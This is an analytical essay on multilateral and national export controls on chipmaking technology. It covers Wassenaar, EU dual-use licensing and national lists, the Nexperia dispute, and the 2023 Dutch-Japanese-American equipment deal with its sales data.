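Wassenaar's defenders mainly point to its breadth. Molnár (2026) called the lists "a public good" in *General Debate Statement*, a speech to an arms trade conference in Geneva that August. Molnár heads the secretariat, so one would expect praise, but the claim also has outside support. The secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries, and CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls. For chips, Taiwan's adoption probably matters more than the membership of most of the 42 countries in the arrangement.

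The lists also give governments legal grounds to act. The EU, for example, bases its common list on the international regimes' lists. If Wassenaar disappeared, its members would have to find a new basis for much of their export law before they could replace the missing entries.

Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI argue that the regimes' lists are easier to defend than a control aimed at one rival, because they apply to all destinations and rest on shared security reasons. Since 2023 China has answered American controls with its own, including some on critical minerals, and Bromley and Maletta think each step makes export controls in general look less legitimate. They also argue that the failure of proposed replacements to catch on is evidence that the old regimes are still useful. It is some evidence, but a new institution is hard to create even when the old one works badly.

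Wassenaar members could not adopt several major proposals after 2022, but their experts had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing in Vienna, and governments later adopted such controls nationally. I think this shows that members could still use the arrangement to draft controls most of them accepted, even when they could not agree to adopt them there.

### "Wassenaar minus one"

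At a January 2024 meeting of their joint Trade and Technology Council, American and EU officials discussed going ahead without Russia. Expelling Russia is the most literal version of this "Wassenaar minus one" idea, and the least likely. Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, so all 42 members would have to agree, including Russia. In CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, published in 2023, former Commerce Department official William Reinsch pointed out that other members would probably oppose the attempt too, so the result might be Wassenaar minus three or four. He preferred small groups of suppliers, one for each technology.

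A new regime with everyone except Russia would avoid its veto, but many countries' laws refer to the existing lists. European governments also worry that a new club would name China as its target and put their trade with Beijing at risk. VDMA, which represents German and other European engineering firms, wanted Wassenaar's members to apply the controls they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them, while two Swedish trade associations asked for a separate EU regime.

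The EU came closest to VDMA's version. By May 2025 all its member states had committed to control additional items that Wassenaar as a whole had not agreed on, and the Commission added those items to the common EU list that September. It did the same in September 2026, adding items that included equipment for inspecting EUV lithography masks and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Russia kept its seat and veto at Wassenaar, but the veto could no longer keep an item off the EU list.

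### The matching lists of 2024

Individual governments had moved sooner. CSIS compiled a timeline of new national controls in 2024, and these are the main entries:

| Date in 2024 | Country | What the new controls covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, 3D printing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
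| 1 July | Italy | Semiconductors, quantum technologies |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, technology for the newest transistor design, 3D printing |
| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, scanning electron microscopes |
| 3 October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

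The three announcements in early September came on consecutive days, which suggests that the governments coordinated them. Several governments cited Wassenaar's troubles as a reason. Japan wanted to "supplement" the arrangement, and Norway argued that controls would be easy to evade unless as many countries as possible adopted the same ones.

The national lists match only roughly. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* says that lists within the EU may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. A company that makes a quantum component may need a licence to export it from one country but not from its neighbour, because their technical thresholds differ slightly. Separate national lists also have no built-in counterpart to Wassenaar's reporting rules, although governments can still tell each other about licence refusals informally.

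### A licence exception for allies that match

In a rule of 6 September 2024, the United States tried to turn these parallel decisions into a system. BIS placed new licence requirements on a group of advanced technologies, then waived them, under License Exception Implemented Export Controls, for exports to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified at the start, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. Together they were eligible for 24 controlled technologies, but each country qualified only for the items it had controlled or had announced it would control.

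If Japan controls a quantum computer component as the United States does, an American seller can ship it to a laboratory in Tokyo without a licence, because Japanese officials will have to approve any later sale to China. A laboratory in a country without a matching control has to wait while BIS considers an application. South Korea was not among the eleven countries, although it belongs to Wassenaar and is one of the world's main chip producers.

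The exception encourages allies to join by making American technology easier to buy for countries that write a similar rule, whereas the Foreign Direct Product Rule relies on threats. Countries can join without a vote, so nobody has a veto, and they can join for one item at a time. The reward is probably modest for a country that buys little of the listed technology from the United States. It also may not outweigh the sales to China that a matching control would put at risk.

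The exception compares what countries control, not how they decide license applications, so it leaves that gap open. CSIS also warns that BIS needs to keep track of which companies in which countries make each technology. If BIS overlooks a producer in a non-member country, members will restrict their own firms while that producer takes the orders. CSIS expects that Washington may return to applying its own law abroad if partners do not adopt equivalent controls.

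### Washington steps back

The system depended on American officials continuing to negotiate with allies. In March 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told staff that he wanted to move away from Wassenaar and the Trade and Technology Council, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek Massive Increase in China Penalties* (2025). *Mixed Messaging* (2025) reports that he called the multilateral system "less effective and less relevant". He planned for Washington to decide what it wanted allies to restrict and then get them to do it.

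Kessler had a point about speed. Wassenaar takes three years to add an entry and Russia can veto it, so it could not have produced the chip controls of 2022. The most important suppliers of chipmaking equipment are also few enough to deal with directly. But Representatives Gregory Meeks and Zoe Lofgren, senior Democrats on two House committees, warned that allies whom Washington bullied or ignored would "increasingly hedge" towards China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums* (2025).

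BIS has cut back its foreign contacts, but the United States has not left the arrangement. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced staff-level contact with foreign governments, according to SIPRI. In January 2026, *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) described coordination with key allies as reduced, "though not eliminated". The United States was still a member at the December 2025 plenary. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026 under a South Korean chair.

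If American specialists attend the Vienna meetings less often, drafting may be affected first. The national lists of 2024 were similar partly because experts from the same governments had already argued over the wording there. Under Kessler's approach, Washington would write the text and allies would accept, amend or refuse it, and any of these responses could open a new gap between national rules.

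## The European Union: one market, many licensing authorities

Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, the European Union has a control list that binds its members directly. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, requires exporters in all 27 member states to have a licence to send anything on that list, Annex I, out of the EU. But each government still decides its own exporters' licence applications and punishes its own offenders. The EU is also a single market, so most goods can move from one member state to another without a licence, even if the two governments disagree about selling them to China.

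### Who decides on a licence

An exporter applies to the authorities of the country where it is established, and a licence from them is valid across the EU. The authorities have to consider their international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, and the risk that the buyer will pass the goods on. The regulation doesn't tell them how to weigh these factors. In 2024 member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). China was the largest destination, with 25 percent of the value.

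Suppose Dutch officials refuse to let a company sell a laser to a Chinese laboratory, and a Belgian company then applies to make the same sale. Belgian officials must check earlier refusals and ask the Dutch whether the two sales are essentially identical. Even if they are, Belgium can approve the Belgian sale, but it must explain the decision to the other governments and the Commission. The Dutch can also ask Belgium to refuse if the sale might harm their essential security interests. Talks on such a request last up to ten working days and are not binding. The Commission cannot order a refusal either.

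The Dutch can block the sale only if the laser is in the Netherlands or will be there before it leaves the EU. In that case Belgium has to consult them, and an objection within ten working days is binding. A company with offices in both countries could weaken this safeguard by moving the laser to Belgium before applying for a licence and exporting it from there. The Dutch could then only make a request, which Belgium could turn down.

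These rules are still stricter than Wassenaar's, because the consultation comes before the decision.

### National lists and Article 10

Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control goods that are not in Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights, and Article 10 lets other states act on that decision. The first state sends its list to the Commission, which publishes it in a compilation. Officials in a second state can then require a licence for the same goods, but only after they tell the exporter that the goods are or may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. Article 10 does not oblige the exporter to apply until then, so the officials need to know about a sale before it happens.

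In its 2024 white paper, the European Commission found that most member states were using or planning to use Article 10 through unpublished individual notices. A government that writes a national list therefore can't tell which other states apply it. Some states' laws do not allow them to publish such measures, and others have no legal basis for a national list.

Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, names only Spain, the Netherlands and Finland as contributors to the July 2026 compilation. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), published that May, shows that 19 member states had reported some measure under Article 9, although several had reported only a power to act. The Commission explained in the white paper that an entry in the annual note has no particular legal effect in other states. Germany and France both control chipmaking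 equipment, but other governments apparently cannot use Article 10 to enforce those controls.

The table shows how the five main national lists stood in these two publications.

| | Chip-related items on the national list | In the July 2026 compilation | Power to control transfers to other member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment | Yes | Yes, case by case |
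| France | Equipment to design, make, test and inspect advanced electronic components | No | No |
| Spain | Manufacturing and inspection equipment | Yes | No |
| Italy | None in the May 2026 note | No | No |
| Germany | Etching equipment, electron microscopes, technology for the newest transistor design | No | Yes |

Italy adopted a list covering semiconductors in July 2024. The list may have dropped out of the Commission's note because Annex I later covered the same items, as it did most of Finland's list.

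The lists also differ in their exemptions. Germany's chip entries exempt exports to a group of close partners that includes the United States and Japan, while the lists in the compilation cover every destination outside the EU unless an entry provides otherwise. Germany's control on technology for the newest transistors does not apply to tool maintenance. The regulation's controls on technical assistance also exempt the minimum maintenance and repair of any item that a member state has licensed for export. Even a common list of machines would therefore leave much of the servicing gap open.

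### From Madrid to Shanghai through Lisbon

Suppose a company in Madrid makes an inspection machine that is on Spain's list but not in Annex I. The company needs a Spanish licence to ship the machine to Shanghai, but not to sell it to a dealer in Lisbon, because Spain has not adopted controls on transfers within the EU. Portugal has no national list, so the dealer can legally send the machine on to Shanghai without a licence, unless Portuguese officials learn of the sale and notify the dealer under Article 10 that it needs one. The European Commission's white paper gives a similar Spanish example and calls the practice "forum shopping".

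A Dutch company would find this harder. Article 11 of the regulation lets a state require a licence for the first sale if the seller or the authorities know that the goods will leave the EU, the state would have required a licence for a direct export, and nobody will process the goods on the way. By May 2026, 13 states had adopted this power, and Flanders had adopted it but not used it. The power doesn't apply if the dealer buys the machine for stock and finds a Chinese customer a year later, because nobody knew the destination at the first sale. It also doesn't apply if a buyer builds a controlled part into something larger.

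The dealer may not know that another government controls the machine's export. Sellers of Annex I goods must state on the invoice or contract that the goods need a licence to leave the EU, but the regulation does not require this for goods on national lists.

The Commission described forum shopping as a risk but named no company that had done it. Forum shopping probably matters little for a large lithography machine, which has few possible sellers and needs its maker's engineers to install it. It would be better suited to chips, instruments and spare parts that a dealer can keep in a warehouse. The Commission also worried that a state may decide against a useful control if it expects only its own companies to lose sales.

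### Germany and the Zeiss optics

Even a strict national list covers only the companies in that country. ASML's optics supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, is in Germany. Dutch licensing officials can stop a finished lithography machine from going to China, but they cannot stop Zeiss from sending optical parts there directly. Those parts would be valuable to Chinese companies trying to build their own lithography machines. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that the United States wanted Germany to stop Zeiss from supplying them.

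Germany had the legal means to do so. Section 6 of its Foreign Trade and Payments Act lets the government restrict an individual transaction to protect the country's essential security interests or foreign relations. The government could also have added optics to its national list, but the version in the European Commission's May 2026 note has no entry for lithography lenses or mirrors. That doesn't prove that Germany refused the American request, because officials may have reached an understanding with the company or relied on entries in Annex I.

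The national list only partly fits the German officials' explanation that a control aimed at one country has to go through sanctions law. Some entries apply only to named countries, such as certain heavy trailers for Pakistan and helicopter parts for Cuba, but none names China. Germany's reluctance to write a China-only control is therefore probably at least as much political as legal.

### What the Commission has changed

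The white paper proposed that governments share their draft lists, that senior officials meet regularly to agree common positions, and that the EU add to Annex I the items that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar. EU ministers responded in May 2024 by proposing regular meetings and asking for "further analysis" of the additions, according to CSIS. In April 2025 the Commission formally recommended that governments exchange draft lists. Every step in the recommendation is voluntary, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its recommendation on coordination of national export control lists* (2025).

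The additions to Annex I have had more effect. Article 17 of the regulation allows the Commission to add only items that member states have committed to control as members of the international regimes. After Russia's veto, there was no Wassenaar decision to rely on. The Commission could rely instead on the extra commitments of May 2025 because, in its words, member states accepted them "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". If the Commission continues to wait for all 27 governments, one of them could probably still keep an item out of Annex I.

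The 2025 update replaced most of Finland's national list, although Finland kept its own entries for high-performance processors such as GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI models. The next update took effect on 20 November 2026. According to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), the update added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography and for cleaning single wafers, and it widened the controls on integrated circuits. Once an item moves from a national list to Annex I, the Lisbon dealer needs a Portuguese licence to export it, which Portugal can still grant where Spain would not.

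A larger reform is running late. The Commission had wanted to evaluate the whole regulation in early 2025, but its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* did not open until 23 July 2026 and closed on 15 October. In the meantime, the Commission has to rely on updates to Annex I. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists seven uses of its delegated powers up to December 2025, six of them to change the control list, and requests a five-year extension of those powers.

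### Nexperia

The white paper had also warned that one state's controls could provoke retaliation against others. A Dutch decision unrelated to export licences led to something similar in the autumn of 2025.

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, produces simple parts such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in large numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the US Entity List since December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the new BIS rule on affiliates of listed companies brought Nexperia under the same restrictions. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which let him block company decisions. The ministry said it feared that Nexperia's technology and production capacity would leave Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, at the request of other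 Nexperia managers.

The Dutch government denied acting for Washington. But court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to win an exemption from the US restrictions.

On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting finished parts. Nexperia sent about 70 percent of its European-made chips to China for packaging, so the ban kept them from coming back. Honda halted its plant at Celaya in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop assembly lines. After Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, Washington suspended the affiliates rule and China began exempting civilian shipments. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

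The affiliates rule had applied to a manufacturer in an allied country, whose government had to respond within days. Karremans acted under Dutch law, but many of the factories at risk were in other countries. Earlier consultation might have given other governments time to stockpile chips, but it might also have given Zhang time to move the assets that Karremans wanted to keep in Europe.

### Why governments keep licensing national

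For years, member states have resisted giving up control over exports. In February 2019, Agence Europe reported that members of the European Parliament had complained that the Council, which represents national governments, had stalled a reform of the previous regulation. Bora and Rueda (2025), in a policy brief for a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, still see the larger member states as a major obstacle to a unified policy.

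The EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Licensing decisions may also depend on intelligence, which governments are reluctant to share with 26 others. The regulation protects defence and commercial secrets when authorities exchange information. The EU AI Act, by contrast, lets the Commission supervise developers of general-purpose models directly.

Trade with China is another reason. SWP, a research institute in Berlin, wrote in 2023 that Germany in particular was trying to protect its business there while staying close to Washington. National licensing lets a government refuse one sale quietly without agreeing to an EU policy on China.

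The arguments for more central control come partly from industry. Bitkom (2024), which represents German digital companies, wants the EU to abolish national lists because they can put one company at a disadvantage to its European competitors without making anyone safer. The Commission argues that a country negotiating alone is easier to pressure, either by allies who want tighter controls or by a rival threatening retaliation. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites American pressure over ASML as an example. SWP thought that Europeans acting together with Japan and South Korea could keep Washington from choosing the controlled items alone.

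Most of these arguments concern who writes the control list. The 2025 and 2026 updates meet many of them, but national officials still decide every licence. The case for a European licensing authority depends on how often one government approves what another has refused. The Commission's figure of 487 refusals in 2024 doesn't show how many of the refused sales went ahead from another member state.

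## The 2023 Dutch, Japanese and American agreement on chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands drew up its national list of chipmaking equipment after reaching a deal with the United States and Japan in late January 2023. The three governments did not publish the terms. Gregory Allen and Emily Benson reported in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* that some officials preferred to call the deal an "understanding", and that everyone involved kept quiet, probably to give China less reason to retaliate.

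The deal had a precedent in July 2019, when the US government persuaded the Dutch to cancel ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to SMIC, according to a Reuters report cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. ASML had no rival in EUV, so the Dutch decision alone was enough to keep SMIC from buying a machine.

The American rules of October 2022 covered far more, including 11 types of equipment that fabs use only for advanced chips and could buy only from the United States. Allen and Benson thought China would need decades to replace these tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Firms in those countries had mostly stayed out of the American specialities, because catching up would have cost billions for a small share of the market. A large Chinese market with no American sellers might have changed their minds. Washington therefore wanted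 the two governments to keep their firms from replacing the American suppliers and to stop sales of advanced lithography machines.

The deal became law in stages:

| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Netherlands | Cancels the licence for SMIC's EUV machine |
| 7 October 2022 | United States | Restricts equipment and services for advanced Chinese fabs |
| Late January 2023 | All three | Reach the unpublished deal |
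| 23 July 2023 | Japan | Starts requiring licences for 23 items |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Starts requiring licences for the most precise immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Adds less precise immersion machines, such as ASML's NXT:1980i |
| 2 December 2024 | United States | Extends its rules to more foreign-made tools, but exempts the Netherlands and Japan |
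| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Adds deposition, cleaning and inspection equipment |
| 28 May 2025 | Japan | Adds etching, deposition, annealing, cleaning and inspection equipment |

Of Japan's 23 equipment items, 11 were for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection, according to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

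By 2025 the Dutch and Japanese lists shared many thresholds. Both cover machines that find wafer defects of 21 nanometres or less, gauges that measure alignment to within 0.5 nanometres, and add-ons that raise an immersion machine's output by at least 1 percent. These entries appear in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), an order in the Dutch government gazette, and in METI's amendments of spring 2025.

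Officials also tightened controls that toolmakers could avoid by redesigning their machines. In 2023 the Dutch controlled one type of deposition machine only if its source vessel could run above 45°C, and Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) lowered the threshold to 30°C. The allies therefore still differ more in timing, licensing decisions and services than in which machines they control.

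### Why immersion DUV machines still matter

The finest detail a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of the light and on the lens's numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. Export lists turn this into a formula:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and a layer of water between lens and wafer raises the aperture to about 1.35. The Wassenaar list sets K at 0.35, which gives a minimum feature size of 50 nanometres. This is above the list's cut-off of 45, so Wassenaar members need not control the machines. The Dutch and Japanese kept the cut-off but set K at 0.25, roughly the physical limit for a single exposure. The same machines then come out at 36 nanometres and need a licence. An older "dry" DUV machine with an aperture of 0.93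 comes out at 52, so it stays off the list.

Neither version of the formula accounts for repeated exposures. A fab can print every second line of a pattern, etch those lines into the wafer, then shift the wafer slightly and print the lines in between. Two exposures reduce the smallest feature from 36 to 18 nanometres, and four can halve it again. This lets a DUV machine do some of the work of an EUV machine, whose light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

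The second pattern has to line up with the first, so the Dutch lists also sort machines by alignment error. An error of 1.5 nanometres is 8 percent of an 18-nanometre line, and an error of 2.4 nanometres is 13 percent. The 2023 list covered immersion machines with a maximum error of 1.5 nanometres, and the 2024 list raised the limit to 2.4.

Repeated exposures are expensive. Suppose a hypothetical chip has ten layers that each need one exposure on an EUV machine or four on a DUV machine. The DUV machine would print those layers at a quarter of its normal speed. If each of the 30 extra rounds of printing and etching also ruined 2 percent of the chips, about 55 percent would survive them.

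The House Select Committee on the CCP judged that ASML's three best immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, could make 5-nanometre and sometimes 3-nanometre chips, though probably with low yields, and that the older NXT:1980i could reach 7 nanometres. ASML told the committee that making 3- to 5-nanometre chips would also require advanced deposition and etching tools, and that the yield "would likely be economically unjustifiable". Both may be right, since a state that wants AI chips for military reasons may accept losses that a commercial firm would not. A fab that has to repeat each exposure also depends more on American and Japanese etching and deposition tools.

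### The legal basis

The Dutch and Japanese governments can legally impose unilateral controls on items that Wassenaar does not cover, and both have done so several times. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter wrote that they cannot in *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a spring 2026 CSIS commentary.

The Dutch order of June 2023, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), applies to equipment that is not on the EU's common list, according to its title. It relies on Article 9, the public-security clause of the EU regulation. Japan's METI described its 23 items as a supplement to Wassenaar and added them by amending a ministerial ordinance under the 1949 trade law. Neither government needed a new act of parliament, although ASML had expected the Dutch government to need one.

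Benson had also helped to write the 2023 paper on the deal, which identified a way for the Dutch to go beyond Wassenaar. That paper expected them to use Article 4 of the EU regulation, which applies when an item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Article 9 was easier to use, because officials didn't have to connect each machine to a weapons programme. (The Dutch order does cite an "Article 4", but it belongs to a Dutch decree on strategic goods.)

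The 2026 commentary is more accurate about what the two governments prefer. In *Wapenexportbeleid* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), a letter to the Dutch lower house, trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said the cabinet would propose the same controls at Wassenaar, where she thought Russia might block them, and pursue the national list in parallel. Benson and Linafelter may also be right that some further steps would need legislation, since neither country has an equivalent of the US persons rule. But leaving an older machine off the Dutch or Japanese list is a policy choice.

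### The wait before enforcement

The American equipment rules took effect within days of their publication in October 2022. Japan's rules took effect 289 days after that publication, and the Dutch rules 329 days after. Both governments had ordinary reasons for waiting. Japan held a public consultation from 31 March 2023, and Schreinemacher told the Dutch parliament that companies needed time to adapt.

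Chinese buyers had the same notice. The Washington Times (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported on the day Japan announced its plan that Chinese chip firms were already stockpiling Japanese supplies. Chinese customs figures put imports of chipmaking equipment at about $5 billion in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Japan had published its final rule on 23 May and began enforcing it on 23 July, and the Dutch rule was due in September, so buyers who expected to be refused later had good reason to buy then. The customs totals include equipment for older chips, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from machines that were about to need a licence.

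In September 2024 the Dutch published their extension of the controls on a Friday and enforced it from the next day. The government said this would spare the industry unnecessary harm, but it also left no time for a rush of orders. By then Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i had been rising for a year. The government went back to giving notice for the 2025 additions, announcing them 76 days ahead.

Chairman John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, complained about this slowness in private letters to both governments in October 2024. They warned that the controls would lose their effect if updating them took a year or more.

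### Licences without a policy of denial

The American rules ban some tools from all Chinese-owned fabs and others only from certain fabs. The text of Dutch and Japanese law does not make this distinction. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes that Japan's list applies to every destination. Exporters need individual permission to ship to China, while a simpler procedure covers 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

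The Dutch order does not mention a policy of denial. Officials weigh each application against the three aims in Schreinemacher's letter: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses, avoiding long-term strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The third aim could justify refusing a sale that might help a Chinese rival, or approving one that pays for ASML's research.

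Allen and Benson warned in 2023 that the Dutch might move to a presumption of denial without announcing it. ASML's sales are the best available clue to what happened. Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i, which needed a Dutch export licence from September 2023, fell to zero in 2024. For these models, the licence requirement seems to have worked as a ban on sales to all of China.

Over the same period, orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled. For most of 2024 it needed no Dutch licence, and the American requirement applied only to a small group of advanced fabs. It has needed a Dutch licence since September 2024, but a year later the Select Committee described it as barred only to particular Chinese companies, so Dutch officials probably approve most of these sales. When they extended the rule, they expected nine applications at first and five a year afterwards, but under EU law one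 licence can cover several machines for the same buyer.

A fab could buy an NXT:1980i for 28-nanometre chips and use it for 7-nanometre ones, or pass it to another fab that does. This weakness doesn't really come from a difference between allies, because Washington also chose to restrict the machine by fab. The committee wants all three countries to ban it throughout China.

The allies treat named buyers differently, because only the American Entity List also covers older tools. Pengxinwei, a chipmaker linked to Huawei, joined the US list in December 2022. From 2022 to 2024 it was among the top 30 Chinese customers of both ASML and Tokyo Electron, but not of any American toolmaker. This is the clearest sign in the committee's findings of arbitrage by a single buyer, although some of the sales may predate the listing.

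### Engineers, spare parts and components

Dutch and Japanese engineers may still work in advanced Chinese fabs, but their governments control some of the know-how they might bring. In EU export law, the "use" of a machine includes its installation, maintenance and repair, and the Dutch list covers technology necessary for the use of listed machines. Sending a Chinese fab the repair know-how for a listed immersion machine would therefore require a licence. METI's summary of its 2023 rule mentions software for using the 23 items and know-how for designing or making them, but not know-how for maintaining them.

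The Dutch list also covers parts specially designed for listed machines. Since September 2024 these have included parts for the NXT:1980i, which gives Dutch officials some control over servicing even without a rule on services. In 2025 the government added the Strategic Services Act as a second legal basis for the order. It described the change as legal tidying, and the list still covers goods, software and technology, but not services. A Dutch engineer can still service an unlisted machine, or a listed one if the job needs no controlled parts or know-how.

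ASML has tried to supply some of this work from the United States. In 2023 and 2024 it applied to BIS several times for licences to ship items to its own repair subsidiaries in China and to two firms the committee links to Huawei, SwaySure and SiEn. BIS had approved none of the applications by the time the committee saw them. But most of ASML's exports to China leave from the Netherlands and need no American licence. Press reports also said the company was upgrading its repair centre in Beijing. The committee would allow some servicing, for example where a lithography machine needs it to remain intact.

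The Dutch and Japanese controls also leave a gap in components. The American rules of 2022 cut off Chinese toolmakers from American parts and expertise, and in December 2022 Washington put China's leading lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, on the Entity List. The Dutch and Japanese lists cover parts for the machines they name. A Chinese toolmaker building its own machine also needs pumps, valves, lasers and lenses, and under these lists a supplier may sell many of them without a licence because they were not specially designed for a listed machine. According to the committee, toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies.

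The committee also worries that Chinese toolmakers will learn from the foreign machines already in China. One Shenzhen government holding company owns the fabs SwaySure and Pengxinwei as well as SiCarrier, a toolmaker that aims to replace ASML. The committee expects the fabs to share with SiCarrier what they learn from their Dutch, Japanese and American machines. The shared ownership makes this plausible, but the committee didn't document a transfer.

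### What the sales figures show

The Select Committee collected sales data directly from the five big toolmakers. It used each company's own financial year, so Tokyo Electron's 2024 ended that March, and converted euros and yen at fixed rates. China spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, which implies about $23 billion in the earlier year. China's share of their worldwide revenue rose from about 25 percent to 39 percent.

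The committee's figures for ASML show what China was buying:

| Share of ASML's machines sold to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share of ASML's revenue was lower, at 36 percent in 2024, because the expensive EUV machines went to other countries. It fell to 27 percent in 2025, according to Benson and Linafelter, and ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026.

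These figures alone don't show arbitrage. Dry machines were not on the 2023 Dutch list, yet China's share of them rose by 28 percentage points, compared with 44 for immersion machines. Much of the growth in both probably came from China's expansion in older kinds of chips. The American firms, which faced the strictest rules, were also selling more in China. Allen found that their revenue there grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024.

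Some toolmakers told the committee that they shipped delayed orders from 2021 and 2022 to China because customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023. The committee's totals fit this explanation, since they imply that the five firms' revenue from outside China fell from about $69 billion in 2022 to about $59 billion in 2024.

Allen thinks stockpiling was the most likely reason for the surge. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese buyers would probably slow down because they were still absorbing earlier purchases. A Lam executive described "inventory stocking" a month later. The share of ASML's sales going to China has fallen since then, as one would expect after stockpiling, but tighter Dutch licensing and rising EUV sales elsewhere would also have lowered it.

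The United States licensed some of the sales itself. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its listed affiliates. BIS approved 110, refused 22 and left the rest pending or returned them. Another toolmaker applied for 66 and received 39, with five refusals. Of the applications it decided, BIS approved 83 percent for the first company and 89 percent for the second. The committee thinks the approved licences were probably for equipment to make older chips. Washington also let South Korean and Taiwanese companies keep buying American tools for their fabs in China. The $38 billion covers all facilities in China, so it presumably includes some of those purchases.

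The best measure of arbitrage is probably sales to companies already on a US government list at the time. In 2024 ASML sold them $2.98 billion of equipment and services, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, and the three American firms together $786 million. The Dutch and Japanese sales are 11 percent of the $38 billion.

That share could be too high, because one of the three lists the committee used restricts only investment, and American firms could often get licences to supply listed companies. It could also be too low, because several Huawei-linked fabs joined the US lists only in December 2024. Four of the toolmakers earned 45 percent of their China revenue between 2022 and 2024 from companies that were on a list by February 2025.

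The American firms' sales to listed buyers fell by 56 percent, or about $1 billion, from 2022 to 2024. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is large enough that it could have taken over much of that business, but the figures don't show whether it sold the same kinds of machine. Part of the loss may also reflect Lam's apparent shift to substitute buyers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to listed companies fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that Washington later listed rose by $2 billion.

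According to a footnote in the committee's findings, American sales to already listed buyers rose 16 percent over the two years, which contradicts the main text. The footnote is probably wrong, because the dollar amounts and revenue shares in the main text agree with each other. If it is right, the American firms' sales to these buyers did not fall, so there were no lost sales for Tokyo Electron to take over.

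### The allies' case for a narrower list

Dutch minister Schreinemacher defended the country's narrow list, telling parliament that the cabinet had chosen the controls with surgical precision to avoid disrupting supply chains and to take account of competition with foreign firms. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), she said the order addressed the most important vulnerabilities without unnecessary disruption to global chip production.

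According to Shilov's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China*, a senior Japanese trade official expected restricting the 23 items to have a limited effect on companies because they "are not areas with large markets". This made the controls easier to accept in Japan, but it also suggests that Tokyo had left the larger markets open.

Both countries also had to consider Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, said in an interview quoted by Allen and Goldston that Dutch alignment with Washington would "not be without consequences". The Nexperia dispute of 2025 showed how quickly Beijing could stop the supply of simple chips to European carmakers.

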